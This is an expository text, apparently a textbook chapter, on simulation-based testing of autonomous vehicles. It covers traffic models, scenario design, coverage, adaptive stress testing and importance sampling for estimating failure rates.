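Driving simulators mostly control the other traffic in one of three ways. The simplest is to replay a recording, so that every other car repeats its recorded movements. The replayed cars behave exactly like real ones until the policy under test departs from what the recorded driver did. If the policy brakes a little earlier than that driver did, the car behind drives into it.

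The usual rule-based alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s* the desired gap, and δ a constant. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to v₀. If the gap shrinks to half of s*, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at a rate of at least 3a. IDM cars react, but only to what is ahead in their own lane, so they ignore a van signalling to move into their lane until it is in front of them.

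The third approach uses a neural network trained on recorded human driving. SMART, a widely used example, predicts the next half-second of movement for every vehicle, and the vehicles it controls can change lanes or make room for others.

Replayed traffic can create false failures and hide real ones. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye et al., 2021) tested one driving policy with replayed cars and then with cars controlled by a neural network. Collisions from behind fell from 60 to 2, but cases in which the policy was too passive rose from 32 to 124. The policy would not set off at a junction while the cars around it stood still. This fault never appeared in replay, because the recorded cars always moved off and the policy followed them. The traffic network, which had also learned by imitation, had the same fault. In some of the 124 cases, the policy's car and the simulated cars may therefore have been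 waiting for each other where a human driver would have gone.

In *AETHER*, a larger comparison with similar results, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving policies through 656 paired episodes, with either replayed or reactive traffic. Collisions that were not the policy's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were collisions from behind, and few followed hard braking. Collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that replay under-counts these collisions, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The policies ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, though the differences between adjacent policies were too small to be reliable.

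Learned traffic models are also less reliable when the tested car does something unusual. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), they caused far fewer collisions than replay, but they collided with the tested car markedly more often once it departed from the recording. They had been trained on recordings that did not cover these situations. A traffic model can therefore match recorded driving closely and still react badly to a new policy, which is when the tester relies on it most.

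Simulators often model pedestrians and cyclists the most crudely. nuPlan is a standard benchmark for planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan's developers left pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A planner can therefore score highly on nuPlan without encountering a pedestrian who hesitates in response to the car.

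### Rankings that depend on the traffic

Replacing the simulated traffic can change which planner scores best. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) retested 14 planners in nuPlan among cars driven by SMART, where researchers had usually used cars driven by IDM. Nearly every score fell, typically by two to five points out of 100 on the main benchmark. Such a drop is weak evidence against any one planner, since the recorded human drives also scored four points lower.

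Scores shifted much more for lane changes in dense traffic. PlanTF, a learned planner, led with 74 points among IDM cars but fell to 42 among SMART cars, behind three other planners. Two other learned planners fell from 61 to zero. Each density had only ten scenarios, so one scenario can move an average by up to ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero in all ten. Rule-based planners lost less, partly because they did not change lanes.

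SMART's cars follow recorded traffic much more closely than IDM cars, so it is tempting to treat the new scores as the correct ones. But another learned traffic model leads to a different conclusion. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used cars controlled by a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise. Both studies tested the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner on nuPlan's hard scenarios:

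| Study and traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Hagedorn and colleagues, IDM | 76 | 68 |
| Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART | 74 | 63 |
| *nuPlan-R*, IDM | 75 | 69 |
| *nuPlan-R*, diffusion model | 67 | 76 |

The studies nearly agree about IDM traffic, so the difference probably comes from their learned traffic models. Each study presents its own model as more realistic than IDM, but the studies disagree about which planner is better.

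Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, scored planners against eight kinds of traffic. Three of these came from a single network that drives aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the reward weights it receives as input. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed and a policy trained against copies of itself scored as follows in six of the eight:

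| Traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Replayed | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 |

Cautious traffic was the hardest for every planner on these scenarios. Cautious drivers who keep giving way can block the road, and a planner that doesn't reach its goal scores zero. If the requirement covered only collisions, the order of difficulty could be quite different.

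On the study's harder scenarios, the self-trained policy also rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars. Longer training did not steadily reduce the difference. A developer who tested the policy only in the traffic it had trained with would have thought it almost never caused collisions.

The scoring method can cause part of a drop in score. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of nuPlan's measures reward closeness to the recorded human drive. As the other cars become more reactive, that drive becomes harder to follow, and a planner loses points for departing from it even if it drives well.

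None of these experiments shows which traffic model is closest to real traffic. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Until someone tests this, scoring highest in only one kind of simulated traffic is weak evidence that a planner is the best.

### Attentive and inattentive drivers

Even with a perfect model of each kind of driver, the average failure rate would depend on their proportions, just as it depended on the share of night trips. Suppose the van collides on 0.1% of runs with attentive drivers and on 2% of runs with inattentive ones. If the developers use inattentive drivers in 10% of their test runs, the overall collision rate is

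0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.29%.

If the real share is 30%, the rate is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.07% + 0.60% = 0.67%.

With a limit of 0.5%, the van would pass in the first mixture and fail in the second. It would reach the limit when about 21% of runs involved inattentive drivers. The simulator cannot show what share of real drivers are inattentive, so someone has to observe drivers on the streets where the van operates.

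A mixed test also gives a poor estimate of the 2% collision rate with inattentive drivers. Of 1,000 runs with the first mixture, only 100 would involve these drivers, and there is a 13% chance that none of those would end in a collision. Testing each group separately gives better estimates, and the developers can recalculate the overall collision rate if the proportions turn out to be different.

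The developers also have to say what the 10% refers to. If 10% of drivers are inattentive and the van meets five drivers per trip, the chance of meeting at least one inattentive driver is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If one such driver is enough to raise the collision rate to 2%, the overall rate becomes 0.88%, three times the first figure. This assumes inattentive drivers are spread evenly through the day. If they are concentrated in the evening rush hour, fewer trips will include one, but some of those will include several.

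### When people adapt to the van

All these calculations treat the population as fixed. The most serious objection to them is that people change their behaviour once the system is on the road. Pedestrians may learn that the van always stops and start to walk out in front of it, and drivers may learn that they can cut in. Knott and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the true distribution of performance in deployment is never available. Testers estimate Σ g(b) F(π, b), where g(b) is the share of policy b in the population before launch and F(π, b) is the failure rate of the van's policy π with b. After launch, the shares depend on π, and no test completed before launch can sample from the new population.

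It is useful to report results separately for each type of driver because the results still apply if the proportions change. If the van's arrival makes drivers careless and the inattentive share rises from 10% to 30%, the rates of 0.1% and 2% still hold, and the overall rate cannot exceed 2% whatever the mixture. Separate results don't help if people start doing something the test didn't include, such as surrounding the van for fun.

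Another approach is to simulate the adaptation. In Li and colleagues' model, pedestrians decide when to step into the road based partly on the approaching car's speed and distance and on whether it gives way. The researchers fitted most of the model to recorded crossings, but few cars in the recordings gave way, so they assumed a value for how strongly pedestrians respond when one does. A developer would need to know the strength of that response to predict how people will treat a van that always stops. The simulated pedestrians also respond only within a run, so they do not become bolder over months of meeting the same vans.

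Real people can take part in the simulation instead. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets a person drive a car in the same simulated traffic as an automated vehicle. But for the published comparison of two planners, the researchers recorded a person's sudden lane changes and deliberate obstruction and replayed them to each planner. This made the comparison fair, but the person could not adapt to either planner. Even in a live session, people have little time to form habits in an hour, and nobody gets hurt if they misjudge the automated vehicle.

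Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate a related difficulty. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share may change from day to day. Tests in visitor and resident mode cover both situations, so developers can at least check how their cars behave in large numbers before many are on the road.

The remaining option is to launch gradually, measure how people behave around the first vans, and recalculate the failure rate before adding more. Unlike the simulated methods, this relies on observed behavior instead of a forecast. But the observations come from a town with few vans. Pedestrians who meet one once a month have little reason to change how they cross the road, and may behave differently when one passes every few minutes.

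## Choosing test conditions to cover the operating domain

The van's developers can test it in the conditions they expect, though they cannot find out before launch how a town will adapt to it. They start from the operational design domain, write scenarios that fit it, and choose exact values to run in the simulator. Even a small domain contains more combinations of values than anyone can run, so they need a method for choosing which to test.

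### From an operating domain to a test case

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common structure for operational design domains, sorting their attributes into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include rain, wind, light and airborne particles. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. For each attribute, the developers state the values for which they designed the van, drawing on the dimensions they listed for their robustness requirements.

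The standard distinguishes this design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions that the van may meet in the town. ISO accepts that in practice no written design domain covers every condition in the target domain. The van therefore needs a safe response for when it leaves its design domain, and the developers should test it in scenarios outside that domain.

A written definition of the operating domain is more useful if software can read it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the standard into a template with built-in checks. In the paper's example, lane widths must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the writer must state whether traffic keeps left or right because the template has no default. Such checks catch forbidden values and blank entries, but not attributes missing from the template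 itself.

A design domain lists conditions, whereas a scenario also describes what happens in them. Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail (functional, logical and concrete), as defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). ISO 34503 adds an "abstract" level between functional and logical.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry as the van approaches |
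| Logical: a range for each parameter | The van is 8 to 20 m away; the pedestrian walks or runs at 1 to 3 m/s; the light ranges from daylight to darkness and the road from dry to covered in wet leaves; the van's path is 0.5 to 2 m from the lorry |
| Concrete: one value for each parameter | 12 m, 1.5 m/s, low sun, wet road, 1 m |

A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, each of which is one context, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that the word "concrete" is ambiguous, because it can mean fixing every road user's exact path or only the values of the attributes. If the tester fixes the pedestrian's path, the pedestrian will keep walking even if the van fails to stop, just as cars in replayed traffic keep to their recorded paths.

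To turn a scenario into a test case, the tester adds pass and fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). Here the van must not touch the pedestrian. It must also get past the lorry within, say, a minute, because otherwise a van that never moved would pass the test.

The van's speed is missing from the parameters because the policy chooses it. A van travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and road friction μ, stops within a distance of

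d = vt + v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.81 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds on a wet road (μ = 0.5), the van needs 9.6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 4.8 metres from 20 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the van can stop in time only if it had already slowed down for the lorry. A tester who fixed the speed at 30 km/h would make the test impossible and would learn nothing about whether the policy is cautious near parked vehicles.

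### Grids, random samples and space-filling designs

The most obvious way to cover a logical scenario is a grid, which includes every combination of a few chosen levels of each parameter. With four levels for each of the five parameters, the grid has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. One run per combination is too few, because a van that fails 20% of the time in some combination would pass a single run there 80% of the time. At 59 failure-free runs per combination, the grid would take 60,416 runs.

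A grid also tests the same few values over and over. If the distances are 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres, all 1,024 tests would miss a fault that occurs only between 13 and 15 metres.

Random sampling avoids this by drawing a new value from each range for every test. But random tests cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. If the developers draw 1,024 tests uniformly at random from the ranges, on average about 37% of the grid's 1,024 cells will be empty. Filling every cell would take about 7,700 tests on average.

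Space-filling designs, the best known of which is the Latin hypercube, spread the tests more evenly. For 16 tests, the developers divide each parameter's range into 16 equal slices and place the tests so that every slice contains exactly one. Each slice of the distance range is 0.75 metres wide, and 16 random tests would typically leave five or six of these slices empty. The guarantee applies to each parameter separately, so a Latin hypercube may still pair every short distance with a slow pedestrian. Developers therefore usually generate many such designs and keep one whose tests lie far apart.

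### Every pair of levels in 16 tests

If developers are worried about particular combinations, they can choose a design that is certain to include them. Sloane, in *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays*, lists a design for five parameters with four levels each in which any two parameters take each pair of levels exactly once. Applied to the pedestrian scenario, such a design gives these 16 tests:

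| Test | Distance | Pedestrian's speed | Light | Road | Gap to lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 1 m/s | Daylight | Dry | 2 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 1.5 m/s | Low sun | Wet | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 2 m/s | Street lights | Wet leaves | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 20 m | 3 m/s | Darkness | Damp | 1 m |
| 5 | 16 m | 1 m/s | Low sun | Damp | 1.5 m |
| 6 | 16 m | 1.5 m/s | Daylight | Wet leaves | 1 m |
| 7 | 16 m | 2 m/s | Darkness | Wet | 2 m |
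| 8 | 16 m | 3 m/s | Street lights | Dry | 0.5 m |
| 9 | 12 m | 1 m/s | Street lights | Wet | 1 m |
| 10 | 12 m | 1.5 m/s | Darkness | Dry | 1.5 m |
| 11 | 12 m | 2 m/s | Daylight | Damp | 0.5 m |
| 12 | 12 m | 3 m/s | Low sun | Wet leaves | 2 m |
| 13 | 8 m | 1 m/s | Darkness | Wet leaves | 0.5 m |
| 14 | 8 m | 1.5 m/s | Street lights | Damp | 2 m |
| 15 | 8 m | 2 m/s | Low sun | Dry | 1 m |
| 16 | 8 m | 3 m/s | Daylight | Wet | 1.5 m |

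Five parameters form 10 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 160 in all. Each test includes 10 of them, so 16 tests are the fewest that could include all 160. Changing one parameter at a time from ideal conditions also takes 16 tests, but covers far fewer combinations:

| How the developers choose 16 tests | Pairs included, out of 160 | Triples included, out of 640 |
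|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 70 | 100 |
| At random from the grid | About 103 | About 143 |
| Orthogonal array | 160 | 160 |

The disadvantage is that a failure is harder to explain. If the van fails test 12, any one of the five values, or several together, could have caused it, and the developers need further runs to find out.

Pairwise tests also miss most failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the van approaches the lorry at 20 km/h. It can stop within 7 metres even on wet leaves, so it normally passes at every distance. But a low sun reflecting off a wet road blinds the camera for a second, which lengthens the stopping distance from 4.8 to 10.4 metres. Test 2 is the only one with a low sun and a wet road. In that test the pedestrian steps out 20 metres away, so the van stops in time. The van passes all 16 tests, but it could not stop in time if the pedestrian stepped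 out 8 metres away in the same light on the same road.

Covering every triple of levels takes 64 tests, and covering every combination of four takes 256. The number of conditions to combine depends on how many it typically takes to cause a failure. NIST, the American standards agency, studied this in conventional software between 1999 and 2004. In one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, two together triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing pairs is not enough, but that testing combinations of four to six values can be "effectively exhaustive".

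This conclusion may not carry over to a driving policy. A typical fault in NIST's studies appears whenever certain values occur together, for example when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. A policy's failures often vary in severity and occur only some of the time under the same conditions, and a neural network computes its output from thousands of pixels. A pairwise design is still a reasonable first check for the van because it needs few tests, but passing it does not show that the untested combinations are safe.

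### Situation coverage

The designs above fix the list of tests in advance. Situation coverage, which researchers at York proposed in 2015, instead uses a record of the situations tested so far to choose the next ones. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a generator that is designed to test every situation once and then repeat them about equally often. The aim is to cover what happens around the vehicle, and counting how many lines of its program have run would not measure that coverage.

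Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, ran an early test of situation coverage by planting faults in the software of a simple simulated car. Situation coverage was only very slightly better than random generation at finding the faults. Hawkins and Alexander suspected that it would be more valuable for complex, mature software.

York researchers have since applied the method to a drone that surveys a mine. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes situations by five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drone has to turn a corner and whether the mine is dark, which gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. In total darkness, the drone turned a corner with the help of its depth camera but then hit a bar. The researchers also planted three faults: a three-second delay in detecting people, a false collision alarm every 20 seconds, and a looser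 rule for when the drone has reached a waypoint. Each caused a violation that the monitoring software detected. This is good evidence that the monitoring works, but the study did not compare situation coverage with any other way of choosing tests. It also used only two levels of light, so it could not show how dim the mine has to be before the drone fails.

A newer version favours dangerous situations over even coverage. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) had a program score each situation's risk using experts' rules, for example that a narrow, dark tunnel is more dangerous than a wide, well-lit one. The program uses fuzzy logic, in which a tunnel can be partly narrow and partly dark, so the score changes gradually. The drone then flew only in situations that scored above 0.7. To test this, Proma made five faulty versions of the flight controller and ran each one ten times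 with every method of choosing situations. The high-risk situations exposed the fault in 48 of 50 runs, and uniformly random ones in 12 of 50.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. Proma does not report how often the original controller fails in the high-risk situations. If that controller also crashes in most of them, many of the 48 detections were caused by hard flying conditions rather than the planted faults. This is plausible, because the drone in the 2025 study crashed in the dark without any planted fault. Checking this would take only about ten runs of the original controller. Testing only high-risk situations also leaves the rest of the domain unexamined, so a fault that appears only in wide tunnels would be missed.

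### Scenario databases

Developers may also overlook events that happen on real roads. Scenario databases reduce this risk by collecting scenarios from recorded traffic, accident reports and expert knowledge. Each database tends to cover one region and use its own format. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) proposes a shared interface that would let a manufacturer search many databases at once.

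Their proposal applies a framework that a United Nations working party is developing for approving automated vehicles. The manufacturer describes the van's design domain and retrieves matching scenarios, perhaps including pedestrians who step out from behind lorries in several countries. It then assigns each test to a simulator, a test track or a public road. For a precise rule, such as a minimum following distance, it submits a table of every test and its result. For a general rule, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, it also has to argue which collisions those are. The authorities review the evidence and can repeat some tests as spot checks.

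Databases built from continuous recordings also show how often each scenario occurs. Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest using this to estimate the total risk,

risk = Σ (frequency of the scenario) × (probability of a crash in it) × (severity of the crash).

The paper describes a process but reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence that the process predicts crashes or that authorities could carry it out. Op den Camp and de Gelder also leave open how to turn a standard like "a competent and careful driver" into a number. Their approach would help most with completeness, because a pedestrian scenario missing from one country's recordings may appear in another's.

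### Edge cases from language models

Databases contain mostly events that somebody has recorded or imagined, but language models can propose new ones. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), two evaluators judged all 25 drone scenarios from a language-model system to be relevant and useful. However, a relevant scenario doesn't necessarily expose a failure.

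*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) measures failures directly. It tests a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. One language model reads the robot's requirements and proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles. A second model criticises the layouts, and the first revises them. The simulator runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or reaches fewer than three quarters of the tiles on average, the first model generates similar layouts. Otherwise it proposes layouts unlike its recent ones. Both models are small enough to run on a laptop.

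Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from this system with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in layouts with 1 to 10 random obstacles and in 79.6% with 5 to 10. In the language models' layouts, the robot succeeded less often and hit more obstacles. The layout with the lowest reward had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point and caused 89 collisions in 50 runs. Each layout has a written description, so engineers can group the failures and look for a common cause.

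The language models' layouts were also less varied. They usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, with the obstacles along the eight compass directions. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles might have produced many of the same failures, but the study did not include one. Some layouts broke the rules with more than 10 obstacles, so failures in them may lie outside the operating domain. Others may have had no solution, since Hodge and colleagues found that the robot could end up boxed in. They recommend their system as a supplement to random generation, which is reasonable given the results.

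### Tests that the developers have not seen

As with AMLAS's verification data, the verification team should choose its own test conditions and keep them from the developers. If the developers know that the pedestrian always steps out at 8, 12, 16 or 20 metres, they may train and tune the policy at exactly those distances, and in a simulator they can repeat each one thousands of times. A good test result would then be little evidence of how the policy performs at 10 or 14 metres.

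The verification team can use the same logical scenario but choose different values and random seeds. It should also look for scenarios of its own, because if both teams work from the same list, they will overlook the same scenarios.

A hidden test set still becomes less reliable each time the developers use it. If passing requires 59 runs without a failure, a policy with a true success rate of 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 separately trained policies of this quality, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes despite being no better than the others. This is true even if every policy faces fresh conditions and the developers learn only whether it passed.

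The verification team can allow for repeated attempts by raising the standard. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5% over 20 attempts, it can allow each attempt a chance of 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%, which requires

n = ln(0.0025) / ln(0.95) ≈ 117 failure-free runs.

This correction fails if the developers also learn which conditions caused the failures, because they can then tailor the next version to those conditions. But they need this information to improve the van, so the verification team should hand over the failed conditions, treat them as development tests from then on, and draw new ones for verification. Hodge and colleagues similarly suggest retesting a retrained policy on both the old edge cases and new ones. Success on the old cases shows that the developers fixed those failures, while the new cases test whether the fix works more widely.

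### What a coverage figure means

Testers often summarise their choice of conditions as a percentage:

coverage = (cells with at least one test) / (all possible cells).

This figure depends on how the testers drew the grid, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know the grid. Suppose the testers have run all 1,024 combinations in the pedestrian scenario, for 100% coverage. They then realize that the pedestrian's clothing matters and add it as a sixth dimension with four levels. The grid now has 4,096 cells and coverage falls to at most 25%, although the tests and the van are the same. The testers could also raise the figure by merging levels. With two levels per dimension, the original grid would need only 32 tests for full coverage.

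Coverage also counts common and rare cells equally. Testers can instead weight each cell by how often it occurs. But for the van that makes 2% of its trips at night, tests on dry and wet days would then reach 98% weighted coverage while missing the night trips, which cause 70% of its failures. Weighting by the harm a failure could do would help, but testers would have to estimate that harm before they had the results.

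Even complete coverage shows only that the tests were run. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), which measures coverage in this way for robot software, states that coverage alone cannot guarantee safety and adds a separate safety check of each run. The proportion of failed tests also does not give a failure rate for real use. If the van fails one of the 16 pairwise tests, it has failed 6% of them, but it might fail in far more or far less than 6% of real encounters.

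The best argument for coverage is that it finds omissions that ordinary sampling would miss. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out in complete darkness onto a road covered in wet leaves. A random sample of 1,000 encounters from real use has only about a 10% chance of including one. A grid of test conditions has a cell for that combination, so a reviewer can see if it is empty. For a similar reason, ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the design domain.

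This defence applies only to dimensions that someone has listed. Within those dimensions, coverage is a sound way to find untested conditions. To estimate how often the van will fail, the developers also need to know how often each condition occurs and how often the van fails in it.

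## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Developers test the van to find failures they can fix and to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use, which helps them decide whether it is ready to launch. These purposes need different methods. A test that favours difficult conditions can find many failures efficiently, but it exaggerates the failure rate unless developers correct for those conditions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The methods it covers treat the system as a black box, so testers choose the inputs and observe the results without analysing the network inside.

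### How a search uses earlier runs

Unlike a grid or a random sample, a search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next condition. It needs a more informative score than pass or fail, because if every run passes, the search has no basis for that choice. For collisions, testers often use the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicle and another road user during a run.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked lorry 16 metres ahead, and the van stops 3 metres short. At 12 metres, it stops 1 metre short. These results suggest trying 10 metres next rather than 18. When light, road surface and the pedestrian's speed also vary, it is less obvious which values to try next, so testers use several general optimisation methods.

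Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current condition and keeps the change if it reduces the miss distance. If the change increases the miss distance by Δ, the method keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a setting that the tester usually raises over time. With β = 2 per metre, a change that adds half a metre has a 37% chance of being kept. Because it accepts some safer conditions, the search can leave a condition where every small change makes the run safer even though a failure exists elsewhere.

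An evolutionary search runs a population of perhaps 50 conditions and favours those with the smallest miss distances. It then combines pairs, for example by taking the distance and light from one condition and the road surface from another, changes a few values at random, and runs the new population. Corso and colleagues note that such methods are not guaranteed to converge but can work well when there are very many possible inputs.

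Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it does more calculation between runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model that predicts the miss distance in untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests a condition where the predicted miss distance is small or the prediction is very uncertain. The usual model, a Gaussian process, becomes impractical with many parameters or many runs.

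With any of these methods, a search that finds nothing does not prove that the van has no failures in that range.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search can also return a failure that hardly matters, such as an unavoidable crash with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. They train an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at each step, such as a sensor error or a movement by another vehicle. The adversary's reward has three parts:

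- at each step, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the assumed probability of disturbance x in state s
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, −d, where d is the miss distance

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum over all steps measures how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives 0.001. Another needs two with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.001, which gives 0.00025. The adversary receives a higher reward for the first collision because three moderately unusual disturbances are more likely together than a sequence containing one very rare disturbance. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then searches for more likely ways to do so.

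Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters for failures, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and found failures in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first alert, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. Another failure required one aircraft to turn unusually fast while the other descended steeply, which the researchers call operationally very unlikely, so even the most likely failure from a given starting position can be improbable.

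They also built a version that looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. Developers can use it to check whether an update to the van has introduced a new fault. The original method explored disturbances with a tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning instead. It found more probable failures, and did so more efficiently.

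### Testing a commercial lorry

Early demonstrations mostly used simple driving software that failed often. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two searches to a commercial planner for driverless lorries, with support from the lorry developer Torc Robotics. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the lorry while noise distorts the lorry's estimate of the car's position. Under plain sampling, a lorry that followed the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner never crashed.

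One search was adaptive stress testing. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a network to generate sequences of noise, keeps the 30% with the smallest miss distances, retrains the network on those and repeats. Each search had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
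| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing caused about 30 times as many collisions as the diffusion method, but it is not necessarily the better search. Warner and colleagues found it prone to mode collapse, in which a search keeps reproducing one kind of failure, and its collisions required much less likely noise. The diffusion method's collisions were more varied, and their noise was about as likely as the noise in plain sampling. An engineer who looked only at the 94.6% figure could fix one fault and overlook several others.

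Warner and colleagues class four of the diffusion method's nine collisions as unavoidable, because the lorry would have had to brake harder than it can. On average, the lorry reached that point only 0.23 seconds before impact. The planner might have avoided those collisions by braking earlier, so it may still have been at fault.

### Why a share of failed tests is not a failure rate

When test conditions are selected for difficulty, the share that end in failure does not estimate the operational failure rate, so the 94.6% measures only how well the adversary learned to cause collisions. None of the 2,000 plain runs in the same scenario ended in a collision, which supports a collision rate below 0.15% for such runs, with 95% confidence.

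The aircraft results show a similar contrast. Lee and colleagues found failures in 18% of the encounters they searched, but a later version of ACAS X had failures in 0.017% of about six million simulated encounters. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* also warns that testers who oversample risky scenarios cannot treat the fraction of their tests that fail as the real-world failure rate.

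They can recover the rate if they know how much they oversampled each condition. Take the earlier example of the van that fails mostly at night, and suppose its testers spend half of their runs on night trips:

| Condition | Share of trips | Share of tests | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 25% | 3.6 | 0.1% |
| Wet | 8% | 25% | 0.32 | 1% |
| Night | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 20% |

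They should expect about 10.3% of the tests to fail. The weight is the share of trips divided by the share of tests. Night trips are 25 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each night failure counts as one twenty-fifth of a failure. The corrected rate is

0.25 × 3.6 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.32 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.04 × 20% = 0.57%,

which is the van's average failure rate in ordinary use.

### Importance sampling

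Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. Its general form is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

P̂ is the estimated failure rate and N is the number of runs. Each xᵢ describes everything that varied in run i, including the disturbances. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. The probability (or probability density) of xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in ordinary use and q(xᵢ) in the tests. The estimate is correct on average if q is greater than zero for every failure that can occur in ordinary use.

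In plain sampling, q is the same as p and every weight is 1. If the true failure rate is P, the estimate's relative error (its standard error divided by P) is

√((1 − P) / (PN)).

With P = 0.0001, a relative error of 10% requires

N = (1 − 0.0001) / (0.0001 × 0.1²) ≈ 1,000,000 runs,

of which about 100 would fail. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a failure rate of about 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs for this precision.

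Now suppose that the testers find a q under which 10% of runs fail, and that every failure has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, as it should be. Its relative error depends only on how precisely they measure the 10%:

√(0.9 / (0.1 × N)) = 0.1, and therefore N = 900.

About 90 failures in 900 runs give the same precision as 100 failures in a million runs. This reduction in runs depends on the failures having equal weights.

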